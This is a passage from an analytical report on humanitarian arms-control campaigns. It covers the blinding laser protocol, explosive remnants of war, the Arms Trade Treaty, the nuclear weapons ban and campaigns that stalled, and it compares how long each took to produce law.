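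Doswald-Beck calls the blinding laser protocol the first ban on a weapon before its battlefield use since 1868, when states prohibited small exploding bullets. Lasers had injured soldiers' eyes before the protocol was adopted, and British warships had carried a dazzling laser in the 1980s, but no country is thought to have fielded blinding lasers in significant numbers.

### What the protocol bans and what it leaves lawful

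Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits members from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, and from transferring them to anyone. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The ICRC had insisted on stating this explicitly because France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively".

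The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale suited cataracts better than laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a number to establish whether someone had broken the rule.

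Several things remain lawful:

- **Ordinary military lasers.** Armies may keep using rangefinders and target designators, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. They must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid this, including training.
- **Dazzling lasers.** The ban covers only permanent blindness. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser able to dazzle at one distance will blind at a shorter one. When the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) asked Washington why it was still developing dazzling lasers.
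- **Lasers used against optical equipment.** The protocol exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of such use.
- **Production and stockpiling.** Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

The exemption for optical equipment caused the most argument. A laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person using them, so NGOs said the exemption came close to leaving blinding lasers unregulated. Doswald-Beck replies that the exemption covers only incidental blinding, and that this blinding is deliberate. Even on her narrower reading, Article 1 protects only unenhanced vision, so a weapon designed solely to blind people looking through binoculars appears to fall outside the ban.

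The conference also dropped a broader rule from the January draft, which would have prohibited using any laser, whatever its design, to blind people permanently as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. A handful of governments worked out the weaker duty to take precautions and presented it as the only possible wording. Many others said they would have preferred a stricter protocol.

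### Nine years or five months

The time the laser ban took depends heavily on the starting point.

| Start of the clock | Time to adoption in October 1995 |
|---|---|
| Sweden's first proposal, 1973 | about 22 years |
| Swedish and Swiss draft resolution, October 1986 | 9 years |
| First ICRC expert meeting, June 1989 | 6 years 4 months |
| ICRC's public brochure, September 1994 | 13 months |
| Human Rights Watch's report, May 1995 | 5 months |

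NGOs never formed a coalition on blinding lasers, so the campaign's length has to be measured from a formal proposal. The 1986 resolution is a better starting point than the 1973 one because it drew in the ICRC, whose work led to the protocol. This choice is a judgement, and it affects the average for all the campaigns.

The public campaign was short because it came late in the process. When Human Rights Watch published its report in May 1995, 25 governments already supported a protocol, a draft text existed, and the review conference was four months away. The campaign's main remaining task was to change one government's position.

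Sweden and the ICRC spent the earlier years persuading governments that blinding lasers were a real weapon and waiting for a conference that could ban them. The landmine campaign led to that conference. Without the campaign, a review in 1995 would have been unlikely, and Sweden and the ICRC might have had to wait much longer.

### Why the great powers accepted the laser ban

The American reversal explains the protocol's timing. The United States could have blocked the protocol, but nine months after opposing it, it joined in adopting a text whose central phrase came almost word for word from Perry's announcement. It is harder to explain why the United States changed its mind.

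The best-supported reason is that the weapons had little military value. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them, by some estimates, without fully fielding a single system. Soldiers firing them could not easily tell whether they had hit anything. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but Pentagon officials also doubted the weapons' military value. Jan Lodal, a deputy under-secretary, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, the department's spokesman said that the LCMS was of little real value and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else.

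The American military was divided over laser weapons. The LCMS programme planned for about 2,500 weapons at a cost of $275 million, and the Marine Corps wanted a laser of its own. But the Marines also worried that enemy lasers would blind their troops, especially those using binoculars and sights. The Pentagon's spokesman described the talks in Vienna as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. A ban therefore offered American forces some protection in return for giving up a weapon of unproven value.

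Horror at the injury helped the campaign recruit doctors and veterans, and Lodal acknowledged that blinding made many people uncomfortable. But horror cannot explain why agreement came in 1995. The injury was just as horrible in 1986, when most governments ignored it, and in 1988, when the Army's lawyers considered it at length and found it lawful. Horror probably mattered most once the military case for the weapon was weak.

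The narrow definition made agreement easier for the United States, Britain and France, which wanted to protect the lasers they already used. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded his policy so that every existing American programme could continue. Yet the United States was willing to go further in practice than it would in a treaty. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, which the Army described as a weapon against optical equipment and which the protocol arguably left lawful.

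These factors were all present in the same case, so it is impossible to tell whether the protocol would have failed if any one of them had been absent. The weapons' low military value was probably the most important, because it meant that the reversal and the cancellation sacrificed little military capability.

### Explosive remnants of war: a duty to clean up

Explosive remnants of war are munitions that failed to explode or that armies left behind, such as shells, grenades, bombs and submunitions. In early 2000 the ICRC and Landmine Action, a British NGO, agreed that the landmine ban had dealt with only part of this problem. An ICRC study in Kosovo found that munitions other than anti-personnel mines had caused more than two thirds of the civilian casualties from these remnants.

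The ICRC tested the idea of a new protocol with government experts in September 2000, then submitted a proposal to the committee preparing the CCW's 2001 review conference. Maresca's *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war* sets out the proposal's four main elements. Those who used munitions would be responsible for clearing them or helping others to do so. They would also share technical information with clearance teams, warn civilians of the danger, and stop using submunitions against military targets in populated areas.

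Support for the clean-up duties came quickly. The Netherlands led the work, and a working paper on how to organise it had 26 sponsors, including the United States, Britain, France and Israel. But Russia and the United States resisted the limit on submunitions, saying existing law was adequate. China, Russia and Pakistan had reservations about the cost of a Swiss proposal to fit submunitions with self-destruct devices. In December 2002 the parties agreed to negotiate on "post-conflict remedial measures of a generic nature" and left the design of submunitions to separate discussions.

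The negotiations took three sessions in 2003. The parties adopted Protocol V on 28 November, about three years after the ICRC's proposal and less than a year after agreeing the mandate. Under the protocol, each side in a conflict must clear the territory it controls once fighting ends, protect civilians there in the meantime, and record and share information about the munitions it used. It must also help, where feasible, to clear munitions it fired into territory it does not control. These rules apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

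Consensus was easier because the protocol on explosive remnants of war bans no weapon and does not require governments to destroy or redesign their weapons or change how they fight. Its main obligations begin after the fighting, and many apply only as far as is "feasible". They do not cover munitions left from earlier wars, and Italy, France and Japan opposed including them. States affected by those munitions may ask other states for help. Measures to make munitions more reliable are voluntary.

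Even so, agreement was uncertain until the last session. The United States had wanted a political document, which it thought would be quicker to negotiate, while nearly every other party wanted binding law. The United States accepted a protocol after several amendments, and the wording on helping to clear territory outside a party's control came from a US proposal. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council supported the protocol.

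Protocol V did not enter into force until November 2006, and not every state that supported the text went on to ratify it. Britain had still not ratified it in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023).

The three-year duration applies only to the part of the ICRC's proposal that succeeded. The CCW never adopted the limit on submunitions, the part that would have constrained how armies fight. That left submunitions to the cluster munition campaign, which won its ban outside the CCW.

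### No new protocol since 2003

CCW parties have not adopted a protocol since then, although they have discussed several:

- **Anti-vehicle mines.** In December 2000 the United States proposed that all such mines be detectable, and that those laid from a distance destroy or deactivate themselves. The experts discussed this until at least 2004 without agreeing to negotiate. An encyclopedia article, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, says that China and Russia opposed the restrictions.
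- **Cluster munitions.** The talks ended without a protocol in 2011, after members of the separate ban treaty rejected a weaker text.
- **Incendiary weapons.** Since 2009 Human Rights Watch has urged governments to tighten the 1980 protocol, which does not cover white phosphorus munitions designed mainly to make smoke. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges* records that Cuba and Russia blocked even informal consultations in 2021, 2022 and 2023.
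- **Autonomous weapons.** These have been on the agenda since 2014 and have not yet produced a protocol.

The consensus rule was the same in 1995 and 2003, so it cannot by itself explain the change. One possible explanation is that relations between the great powers have worsened. The consortium notes that humanitarian disarmament emerged in a period of relative security after the Cold War, and that the international environment has since become more hostile.

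Another possibility is that the later proposals would have required more of governments, by restricting weapons that major armies already had or were developing. The talks of 2001 to 2004 support this explanation, because governments in the same expert group and political climate agreed on clean-up duties but not on limits for submunitions or anti-vehicle mines.

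## Nuclear weapons and the arms trade: treaties adopted by majority vote

Two campaigns have won treaties through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, nine and a half years after the Control Arms coalition launched. A conference convened by the Assembly adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, just over ten years after its campaign launched. Both campaigns took about twice as long as those against landmines and cluster munitions.

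### The arms trade: two failed conferences and a vote

No global treaty set standards for the trade in conventional weapons when Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of small arms NGOs launched Control Arms in October 2003. The coalition wanted governments to refuse arms sales likely to contribute to serious human rights abuses or violations of the laws of war, but it did not ask for a ban.

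In June 2006 campaigners gave the UN Secretary-General a petition of a million people's photographs. Seven governments, including Britain, a major arms exporter, then drafted a resolution, which the General Assembly passed in December 2006 by 153 votes to one, with 24 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Russia, China and India abstained. The Assembly asked governments for their views and set up a group of experts, but did not yet open negotiations.

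The United States changed its position in October 2009, under President Obama, and offered to support a treaty if negotiators worked by consensus. The Assembly accepted this condition in December 2009, when it called a negotiating conference for 2012. The condition brought the world's largest arms exporter into the talks but gave every state a veto.

The conference met in New York for four weeks in July 2012. Its Argentine president, Roberto García Moritán, circulated a final draft the day before the deadline. On the last day the United States said it needed more time, Russia and several others agreed, and the conference ended without a treaty. Fifty-one US senators had just written to Obama to oppose the draft, and a presidential election was less than four months away.

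The Assembly called a second conference for 18 to 28 March 2013, again under the consensus rule. It also asked the conference's president to report back as soon as possible so that it could take up the matter quickly. This time the United States was ready to accept the text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the last day. Kenya, speaking for a group of supporters, asked for the text to go to the Assembly. On 2 April, five days later, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against it, and Russia, China and India again abstained.

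### What the vote could and could not do

The consensus rule applied to the conference but not to the Assembly that had convened it. Supporters could therefore take the finished text to the Assembly, where the three objectors could not block it, without having to persuade them or start new talks elsewhere, as Canada and Norway had done.

However, the vote came only after negotiators had spent years writing a treaty that exporters could accept. A government must refuse a sale if it finds an "overriding" risk of serious violations, a looser test than the coalition wanted. The treaty also applies fewer of its rules to ammunition than to weapons.

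Supporters could have asked for a vote in July 2012 too, but the states asking for more time then included the United States and Russia, and a treaty without the biggest exporters would have been much less useful. By March 2013 only three states openly objected, and their absence would make little difference to the arms trade. The Arms Trade Treaty therefore shows that a vote can overcome a few isolated opponents, but not that it can produce a treaty when a major power is determined to block it.

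The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. In *Status of Participation*, Solmirano (2026) counts 118 members and 25 states that have signed but not joined. The United States, one of the 25, signed in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China joined in 2020, and Russia has never signed.

### The nuclear campaign, 2007 to 2016

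International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors, started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which launched internationally in Vienna on 30 April 2007 at a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 1968 treaty allows only five states to have nuclear weapons and obliges all its members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Its members review it about every five years and decide by consensus.

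ICAN's founders took the landmine campaign as a model, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *ICAN's mission*, but their first demand was different. They called for a nuclear weapons convention, according to ICAN's timeline. This treaty to abolish the weapons would have needed the consent of the states that owned them. In its first three years the campaign gathered endorsements from the Dalai Lama and the UN Secretary-General, but no government offered to host negotiations.

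The campaign had its first success with governments in May 2010, when the NPT review conference expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The five recognised nuclear powers accepted the phrase, which committed them to nothing new but gave other governments an agreed text to build on. Norway paid for an ICAN office in Geneva in 2011. In April 2012 more than 150 campaigners met in Vienna to plan for a ban and agreed to stress the harm that nuclear weapons do to people.

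The steps that followed each had a recorded number of states behind them.

| Date | Step | States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Oslo conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons | 127 attended |
| February 2014 | Second conference, in Nayarit, Mexico | 146 attended |
| December 2014 | Third conference, in Vienna | 158 attended |
| December 2014 onwards | Humanitarian Pledge | 127 endorsed it |
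| August 2016 | UN working group recommends negotiations | 68 for, 22 against, 13 abstentions |
| October 2016 | General Assembly's disarmament committee backs negotiations | 123 for, 38 against, 16 abstentions |
| December 2016 | Full Assembly gives the mandate | 113 for, 35 against, 13 abstentions |
| July 2017 | Conference adopts the treaty | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstention |
| January 2021 | Treaty enters into force | 50 ratifications needed |

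The three conferences reviewed evidence and did not negotiate treaty text. Their main finding, according to the chairs' summaries collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, was that no state or international body could give adequate help after a nuclear explosion, and that probably none ever could. Campaigners recall in Just Security's *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* that they also used the meetings to circulate records of accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons. In Nayarit, the Mexican chair called for a process with a fixed timetable that would lead to binding law.

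The United States attended one of these conferences, in Vienna, although Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat and leading supporter of the ban, wrote that the nuclear-weapon states boycotted them. The US delegation acknowledged the harm done by nuclear testing and said that it did not support "a nuclear weapons convention, a ban, or a fixed timetable" for elimination.

### The Humanitarian Pledge and the mandate

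At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged in its own name to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". According to ICAN, 127 states endorsed this text, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. Austria set no deadline and did not explicitly call for a new treaty, whereas Canada and Norway had each set a date. Because a vague pledge is easier to endorse, the number of endorsements is not directly comparable with the number of states that backed the earlier campaigns.

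Broader statements of concern drew more signatures but reflected less commitment. In April 2015 Austria delivered a statement for 159 states that wanted nuclear weapons never to be used again under any circumstances. Two days later Australia delivered one for 26 states, most of them US allies, which welcomed Austria's statement but argued for gradual steps that involved the nuclear powers. Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan signed both statements, and none of them has joined the ban.

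The 2015 NPT review conference ended without agreement. As with landmines and cluster munitions, failure in a consensus forum helped supporters of a ban argue for negotiating elsewhere. In December 2015 the Assembly set up a working group on nuclear disarmament, open to all UN members, which met in Geneva during 2016. An August 2016 article on the ICRC's blog reported that most states in the group supported negotiating a ban. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, but several of their allies attended and argued against a ban. The chairman hoped to adopt the group's report by consensus, but Australia called for a vote, which supporters of a ban won easily.

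The Assembly then voted to hold negotiations in 2017. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly also decided that its own rules of procedure would apply unless participants agreed otherwise, so the negotiators could adopt a treaty by vote from the start. In the arms trade talks, supporters had been able to adopt a treaty by vote only after two conferences failed.

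### Why the talks took only months

Negotiators met in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, about four weeks in all. They finished six and a half months after the Assembly gave them a mandate, partly because determined opponents stayed away. On the opening day the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with envoys from about twenty allied countries to explain why they would not take part. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to join the talks, and its vote against the treaty did not change the outcome.

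By then supporters had also settled most of the argument among themselves. The three conferences and the working group had given them four years to agree that the weapons' effects were unacceptable and that a ban should come before disarmament. Docherty, who took part in the negotiations, adds that the landmine and cluster munition treaties served as a model. The negotiators borrowed from them the duties to help victims, clean up contaminated land and encourage other states to join.

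The negotiators also saved time by postponing the hardest subject. Article 4 describes how a nuclear-armed state could join and destroy its arsenal under supervision, but it does not set the deadlines or, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes, specify which authority would verify the destruction. It left both decisions to the members, who set the deadlines at their first meeting, in June 2022. Rules for dismantling warheads under inspection would probably have taken years to write, and no state with warheads was there to negotiate them.

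The arms trade talks provide a useful comparison, because the same Assembly convened both.

| | Arms trade | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign launched | October 2003 | April 2007 |
| Assembly gives a negotiating mandate | December 2009 | December 2016 |
| Treaty adopted | April 2013 | July 2017 |
| Treaty in force | December 2014 | January 2021 |
| Launch to mandate | 74 months | 116 months |
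| Mandate to adoption | 40 months | 6 months |
| Launch to adoption | 114 months | 122 months |
| Adoption to entry into force | 21 months | 42 months |

The voting rule explains only part of the gap between the arms trade treaty's 40 months and the nuclear treaty's six. The Assembly had scheduled the first arms trade conference for 2012, so about 31 of the 40 months passed before negotiators were due to produce a treaty. The arms trade talks also included the main exporters, while the nuclear talks included no nuclear-armed state. The nuclear campaign spent its time before the talks, building a majority for a mandate, and took slightly longer overall.

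### Ten years or seventy

Chatham House points out that people have opposed nuclear weapons on humanitarian grounds for as long as the weapons have existed. Early critics included scientists who had helped to build the bomb. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, concerned atomic energy and called for the elimination of atomic weapons. Later campaigns included the Pugwash conferences of scientists, from 1957, and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, from 1958.

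Docherty treats the nuclear ban treaty as the latest step in humanitarian disarmament, after the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, whereas Dunworth, in *The Humanitarian Campaigns against Nuclear Weapons* (2020), sees it as the culmination of more than seventy years of campaigning. She argues that the early anti-nuclear movements already relied on health and environmental arguments, and that citizens' groups were central from the beginning. On her view, saying the treaty took ten years leaves out most of the work.

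Dunworth's history is persuasive, but dating this campaign from the 1940s would make it hard to compare with the others. The ICRC was concerned about landmines in the 1950s, yet the start date used here for that campaign is 1992, when its coalition was publicly founded. By the same rule, the nuclear weapons campaign began in 2007. However, earlier movements left ICAN with doctors' associations, survivors' groups and a sympathetic public, which a campaign on an unfamiliar weapon would have to build for itself. Ten years may therefore be too short an estimate for new subjects.

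The count could also reasonably start later, in April 2012, when campaigners met to plan for a ban. ICAN had first asked for a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, but it obtained a ban that no nuclear-armed state has accepted. From the later date, the campaign took 62 months, close to the 59 for landmines and 54 for cluster munitions. This suggests that such campaigns move at a similar pace once they ask for something willing states can do without the others. But the later start leaves out the years spent on a demand that failed, and a forecaster cannot know in advance whether a campaign will have to change its demand.

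### The case for the ban

Supporters do not claim that the treaty eliminates any weapons by itself. Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, argues that a ban was the one major step that non-nuclear states could take without the cooperation of nuclear-armed states. He thinks states are more likely to give up a weapon that is illegal and morally unacceptable than one whose owners keep praising its value. He therefore argues that a general ban has to come first, citing the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

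Human Rights Watch made a similar prediction in September 2017. It expected growing stigma to eventually force countries outside the treaty to give up their nuclear weapons, as it believed was happening with landmines.

Supporters also value the treaty as law for most states. Kmentt says that states without nuclear weapons have their own security interests because a nuclear war would affect them too. The treaty obliges its members to keep their existing nuclear inspection agreements, and he thinks it supports the NPT by countering the idea that nuclear weapons are desirable.

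### The case against it

Opponents' first objection is that the nuclear-armed states are absent. In their 2015 statement, Australia and its partners said nuclear weapons could be eliminated only through "substantive and constructive engagement" with the states that possess them, and added, "There are no short cuts." At the Vienna conference the United States argued for gradual steps, noting that it had cut its stockpile by 85 per cent since 1967. On the day negotiators adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join it.

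A second objection, as summarized in NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, is that the ban is divisive, could undermine the NPT and could make further progress harder. The US State Department called the ban a distraction at best. Some critics add that public pressure will affect democracies but not autocracies.

Kmentt answers that the ban cannot be a distraction from other steps, because nobody is taking them, and that nuclear-armed states call it divisive only because they refuse to take part. He accepts that democracies will debate the matter more openly, but says the same is true of human rights and climate policy. He rejects the charge that the ban is useless without the nuclear powers, arguing that it creates a legal basis for when they are ready.

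His precedents do not fully support that last reply. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest chemical arsenals, took part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention and had already agreed between themselves to destroy most of their stocks. The landmine treaty is a closer comparison because the great powers stayed outside it too, but no government based its defence on anti-personnel mines the way nuclear powers rely on deterrence.

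The record since 2017 gives neither side much support. In November 2026 the president of the General Assembly said that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is likely to grow (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). The stigma has not yet reduced arsenals, but the gradual approach has stalled as well. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the last three NPT review conferences have failed to reach consensus.

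### Membership and the 2026 review conference

The treaty needed fifty ratifications, and Honduras supplied the fiftieth on 24 October 2020. It entered into force ninety days later, on 22 January 2021. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that 99 states, a majority of the world's countries, had signed, ratified or acceded by late September 2025. By November 2026 the treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories.

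Membership growth has slowed sharply. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists 51 ratifications and accessions by the end of 2020, 17 more in 2021 and 2022, and only six from 2023 to 2025. Some prominent supporters have not joined. Brazil, one of the six governments in the core group behind the negotiations, has signed but not ratified. Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference, has not signed. In Asia, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of 45 states as members, signatories or other supporters, but the region's five nuclear-armed states, Japan and South Korea remain opposed.

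Members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals. In the conference's most practical result, members agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund, so the mechanism has no long-term source of money yet.

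## Campaigns that have not produced binding law

In the autumn of 2003, NGOs launched three weapons campaigns within two months of each other. The Cluster Munition Coalition won its ban in four and a half years, and Control Arms won the Arms Trade Treaty in nine and a half. The International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons still has no treaty after 23 years. Four other efforts have also ended or stalled without the law their supporters wanted.

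| Weapon | Start | Demand | Best result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arms | May 1999 | Curbs on their spread and misuse | Non-binding UN programme, 2001 | NGOs disagreed about what to ask for |
| Anti-vehicle mines | December 2000 | Mines that detectors can find and that disable themselves | None; talks failed in 2006 | Consensus rule in the CCW |
| Depleted uranium | October 2003 | Ban on uranium weapons | UN General Assembly resolutions | No sponsor government |
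| Incendiary weapons | 2009 | Closing gaps in the 1980 protocol | None | Consensus rule in the CCW |
| Explosive weapons in populated areas | March 2011 | Limits on use in towns and cities | Political declaration, 2022 | Governments accepted political but not legal limits |

### A political text instead of a treaty

NGOs formed the International Network on Explosive Weapons in Geneva on 29 March 2011. Bombs, shells and rockets killed or injured about 280,000 civilians between 2013 and 2023, over 90 per cent of them in populated areas, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Almost every army depends on these weapons, so the network asked governments to change where and how they use them rather than give them up.

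Experts met between 2013 and 2015. Regional meetings in Maputo in 2017 and Santiago in 2018 built support, and Ireland led consultations among governments from 2019 to 2022. The resulting declaration commits governments to adopt national policies restricting the use of explosive weapons where civilians would suffer. Under the declaration, military planners should also consider indirect effects, such as the loss of a hospital or power plant. The consortium counted 87 endorsing states in about 2024.

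The declaration came eleven years and eight months after the network was founded, which is longer than any of the coalitions that won a treaty needed. The non-binding text was not quicker in this case, although the United States had argued for one on grounds of speed in the talks on explosive remnants of war. The campaign also had a sponsor in Ireland, which did much of what Canada and Norway had done for earlier campaigns. The most likely reason it did not produce a treaty is that governments were being asked to restrict weapons they expect to use in any war.

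The small arms campaign also ended up with a political text, but in this case because its members disagreed. Eight NGOs founded the International Action Network on Small Arms in October 1998 and launched it publicly in The Hague in May 1999. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe how these NGOs disagreed from the start. Amnesty International saw small arms as a human rights problem, Oxfam and Pax Christi as a development and governance problem, and four others as a conflict prevention problem. Amnesty and Oxfam wanted a treaty on arms transfers. Human Rights Watch worried about the political consequences of seeking to prohibit transfers, given the strength of the American gun lobby.

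Campaigners had argued successfully that landmines were indiscriminate because they explode under whoever steps on them. That argument was also harder to make about small arms, because a soldier with a rifle can choose a target.

In July 2001 UN members agreed a non-binding programme of action against the illicit trade in small arms. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the illicit trade without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, but on 29 October 2026 it had to vote, and approved that year's resolution by 178 to one. The United States cast the only vote against, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

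The small arms campaign was only a partial failure, because Amnesty and Oxfam pursued their demand for a transfer treaty through Control Arms and won it in 2013. Counting the older small arms network as a complete failure and Control Arms as a success would treat one line of campaigning as two independent cases.

### Proposals blocked in the CCW

Human Rights Watch has tried to tighten the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. It has said that a complete ban would do the most good, but has asked at a minimum for two changes. The first would extend the definition, which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, to munitions that do so as a side effect. The second would extend the protocol's ban on using air-dropped incendiary weapons in civilian areas to ground-fired ones.

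Both gaps apply to white phosphorus artillery shells. The campaigners' guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic includes a photograph of such shells bursting over the port of Gaza City in October 2023.

The proposal has not reached negotiations, and the Harvard guide reported in May 2026 that Russia was still blocking discussion of the protocol. Disputes over the rules of procedure had also deadlocked the CCW's recent annual conferences, according to the Geneva demining centre GICHD.

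The proposal on anti-vehicle mines was milder and had a more powerful sponsor, the United States, but China and Russia opposed it. The talks failed in 2006, and the CCW parties also refused that year to negotiate on cluster munitions.

The consensus rule stopped both proposals, as it has so far stopped a treaty on autonomous weapons. It had also stopped the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, until Canada and Norway moved those negotiations to separate processes. Nobody did that for incendiary weapons or anti-vehicle mines. It would have made little sense for anti-vehicle mines, because the purpose was to bind large military powers, and those that objected would not have joined. A separate treaty on incendiary weapons seems more feasible, since a majority could agree on stricter rules for themselves, but Human Rights Watch has had neither a dedicated coalition nor a government willing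 to host talks.

### Depleted uranium: a campaign without a sponsor

Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment removes most of the isotope used in reactors and bombs. It is very dense, so armies use it in armour and armour-piercing shells. Since the 1991 Gulf War, veterans, doctors and NGOs have worried about the dust these shells leave behind.

Grassroots groups and experts launched a campaign in Berlaar, Belgium, on 13 October 2003 for a ban on uranium weapons and soon had a draft treaty, according to the British Campaign Against Depleted Uranium. They considered asking for a moratorium first but decided to seek a ban. A campaigner's account published by IKFF, a Norwegian women's peace organisation, says they modelled their work on the cluster munition campaign.

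At a campaign meeting, the lawyer Manfred Mohr reviewed the possible routes to a ban on depleted uranium weapons. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium concluded that a separate treaty was the best route because it was concerned that the United States could veto a ban in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The campaign's early progress resembled that of the successful campaigns. Belgium's parliament voted for a national ban on depleted uranium, which took effect in June 2009, and Costa Rica later passed one. Indymedia UK's *UK Network launched as Belgium bans depleted uranium* (2009), a campaign release, reported that 141 states had supported a resolution calling on UN agencies to update their research. That was more than the 123 that voted to open talks on a nuclear ban in 2016, but the depleted uranium resolution called for much less from governments.

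Canada announced a treaty process within twenty months of Belgium outlawing landmines in 1995, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions before the end of 2006, the year Belgium outlawed them. Campaigners hoped Belgium itself might lead on uranium weapons, according to the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium, but no government has convened negotiations. Norway helped fund the campaign coalition, ICBUW, from 2009 but did not offer to host talks. Other national efforts failed, including a New Zealand bill that ICBUW's archive, *Legal documents*, lists as rejected.

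In a 2014 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter attributes the campaign's difficulties partly to the kind of problem it addresses. Leading NGOs look for issues that have both personal testimony and statistics, and where the weapon clearly causes the harm. Uranium weapons had plenty of testimony, especially from Iraq, but few large health studies. The subject also spans health, the environment and arms control, and her research found that such subjects struggle most to get onto NGOs' agendas. The coalition's coordinator, Doug Weir, told her that uranium in the body was certainly harmful and that the open question was how much civilians were exposed to it.

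Scientists and campaigners argued about the danger in the comments under her post. A chemist who had worked with related elements thought uranium was hazardous mainly as a poisonous heavy metal and posed little radiation risk, and that food, shelter and explosives clearance should come first in Iraq. Weir replied that contaminated vehicles were a particular risk. He cited uranium particles that had changed little in thirty years at a damp British firing range, and pointed out that governments had no duty to say where they had fired the shells.

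The campaign lacked evidence partly because of its low standing. Carpenter reports that the coalition could do research in Iraq only after it partnered with the Dutch NGO PAX, which already had a programme there. So the evidence may have been weak because the harm was small, or because nobody had paid to measure it. Either way, a government considering whether to stake its reputation on a treaty had much less evidence than Norway had after the war in Lebanon.

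The coalition later adjusted its demands, asking for transparency about where armies had fired the shells and for precaution while the science was uncertain. It also presented uranium as one of several "toxic remnants of war", which linked the issue to the existing law on explosive remnants. Carpenter thought in 2014 that this might be working, but twelve years later there is still no treaty.

### Causes that never became campaigns

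These five cases left a record, but Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, argues that since the early 1990s campaigners have overlooked at least as many comparable weapons as campaigns have banned. She contrasts landmines and blinding lasers, which were subject to international bans, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which the main organisations were not then seriously considering. A preview of her later book, published on the blog Duck of Minerva, adds fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel to produce a large blast, and weapons designed to cause pain.

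Carpenter's explanation is gatekeeping by leading organisations. Someone who wants a weapon banned first has to persuade one of them to take up the cause, and most fail. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), she and three co-authors ran focus groups with practitioners to find out how these organisations choose causes. The practitioners named five kinds of factor, from the skill of the person proposing the cause to the wider political climate. When they judged particular causes, they relied most consistently on the nature of the problem and on relations between organisations in the network.

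Autonomous weapons nearly went without a campaign. Academics had been raising concerns since 2004, but when Carpenter asked leading disarmament NGOs about the subject in 2009, one person told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no NGO had formally put it on its agenda. The campaign launched two years later, after the ICRC's president and then Human Rights Watch took up the subject. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners chose a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium or drones, which already worried the public.

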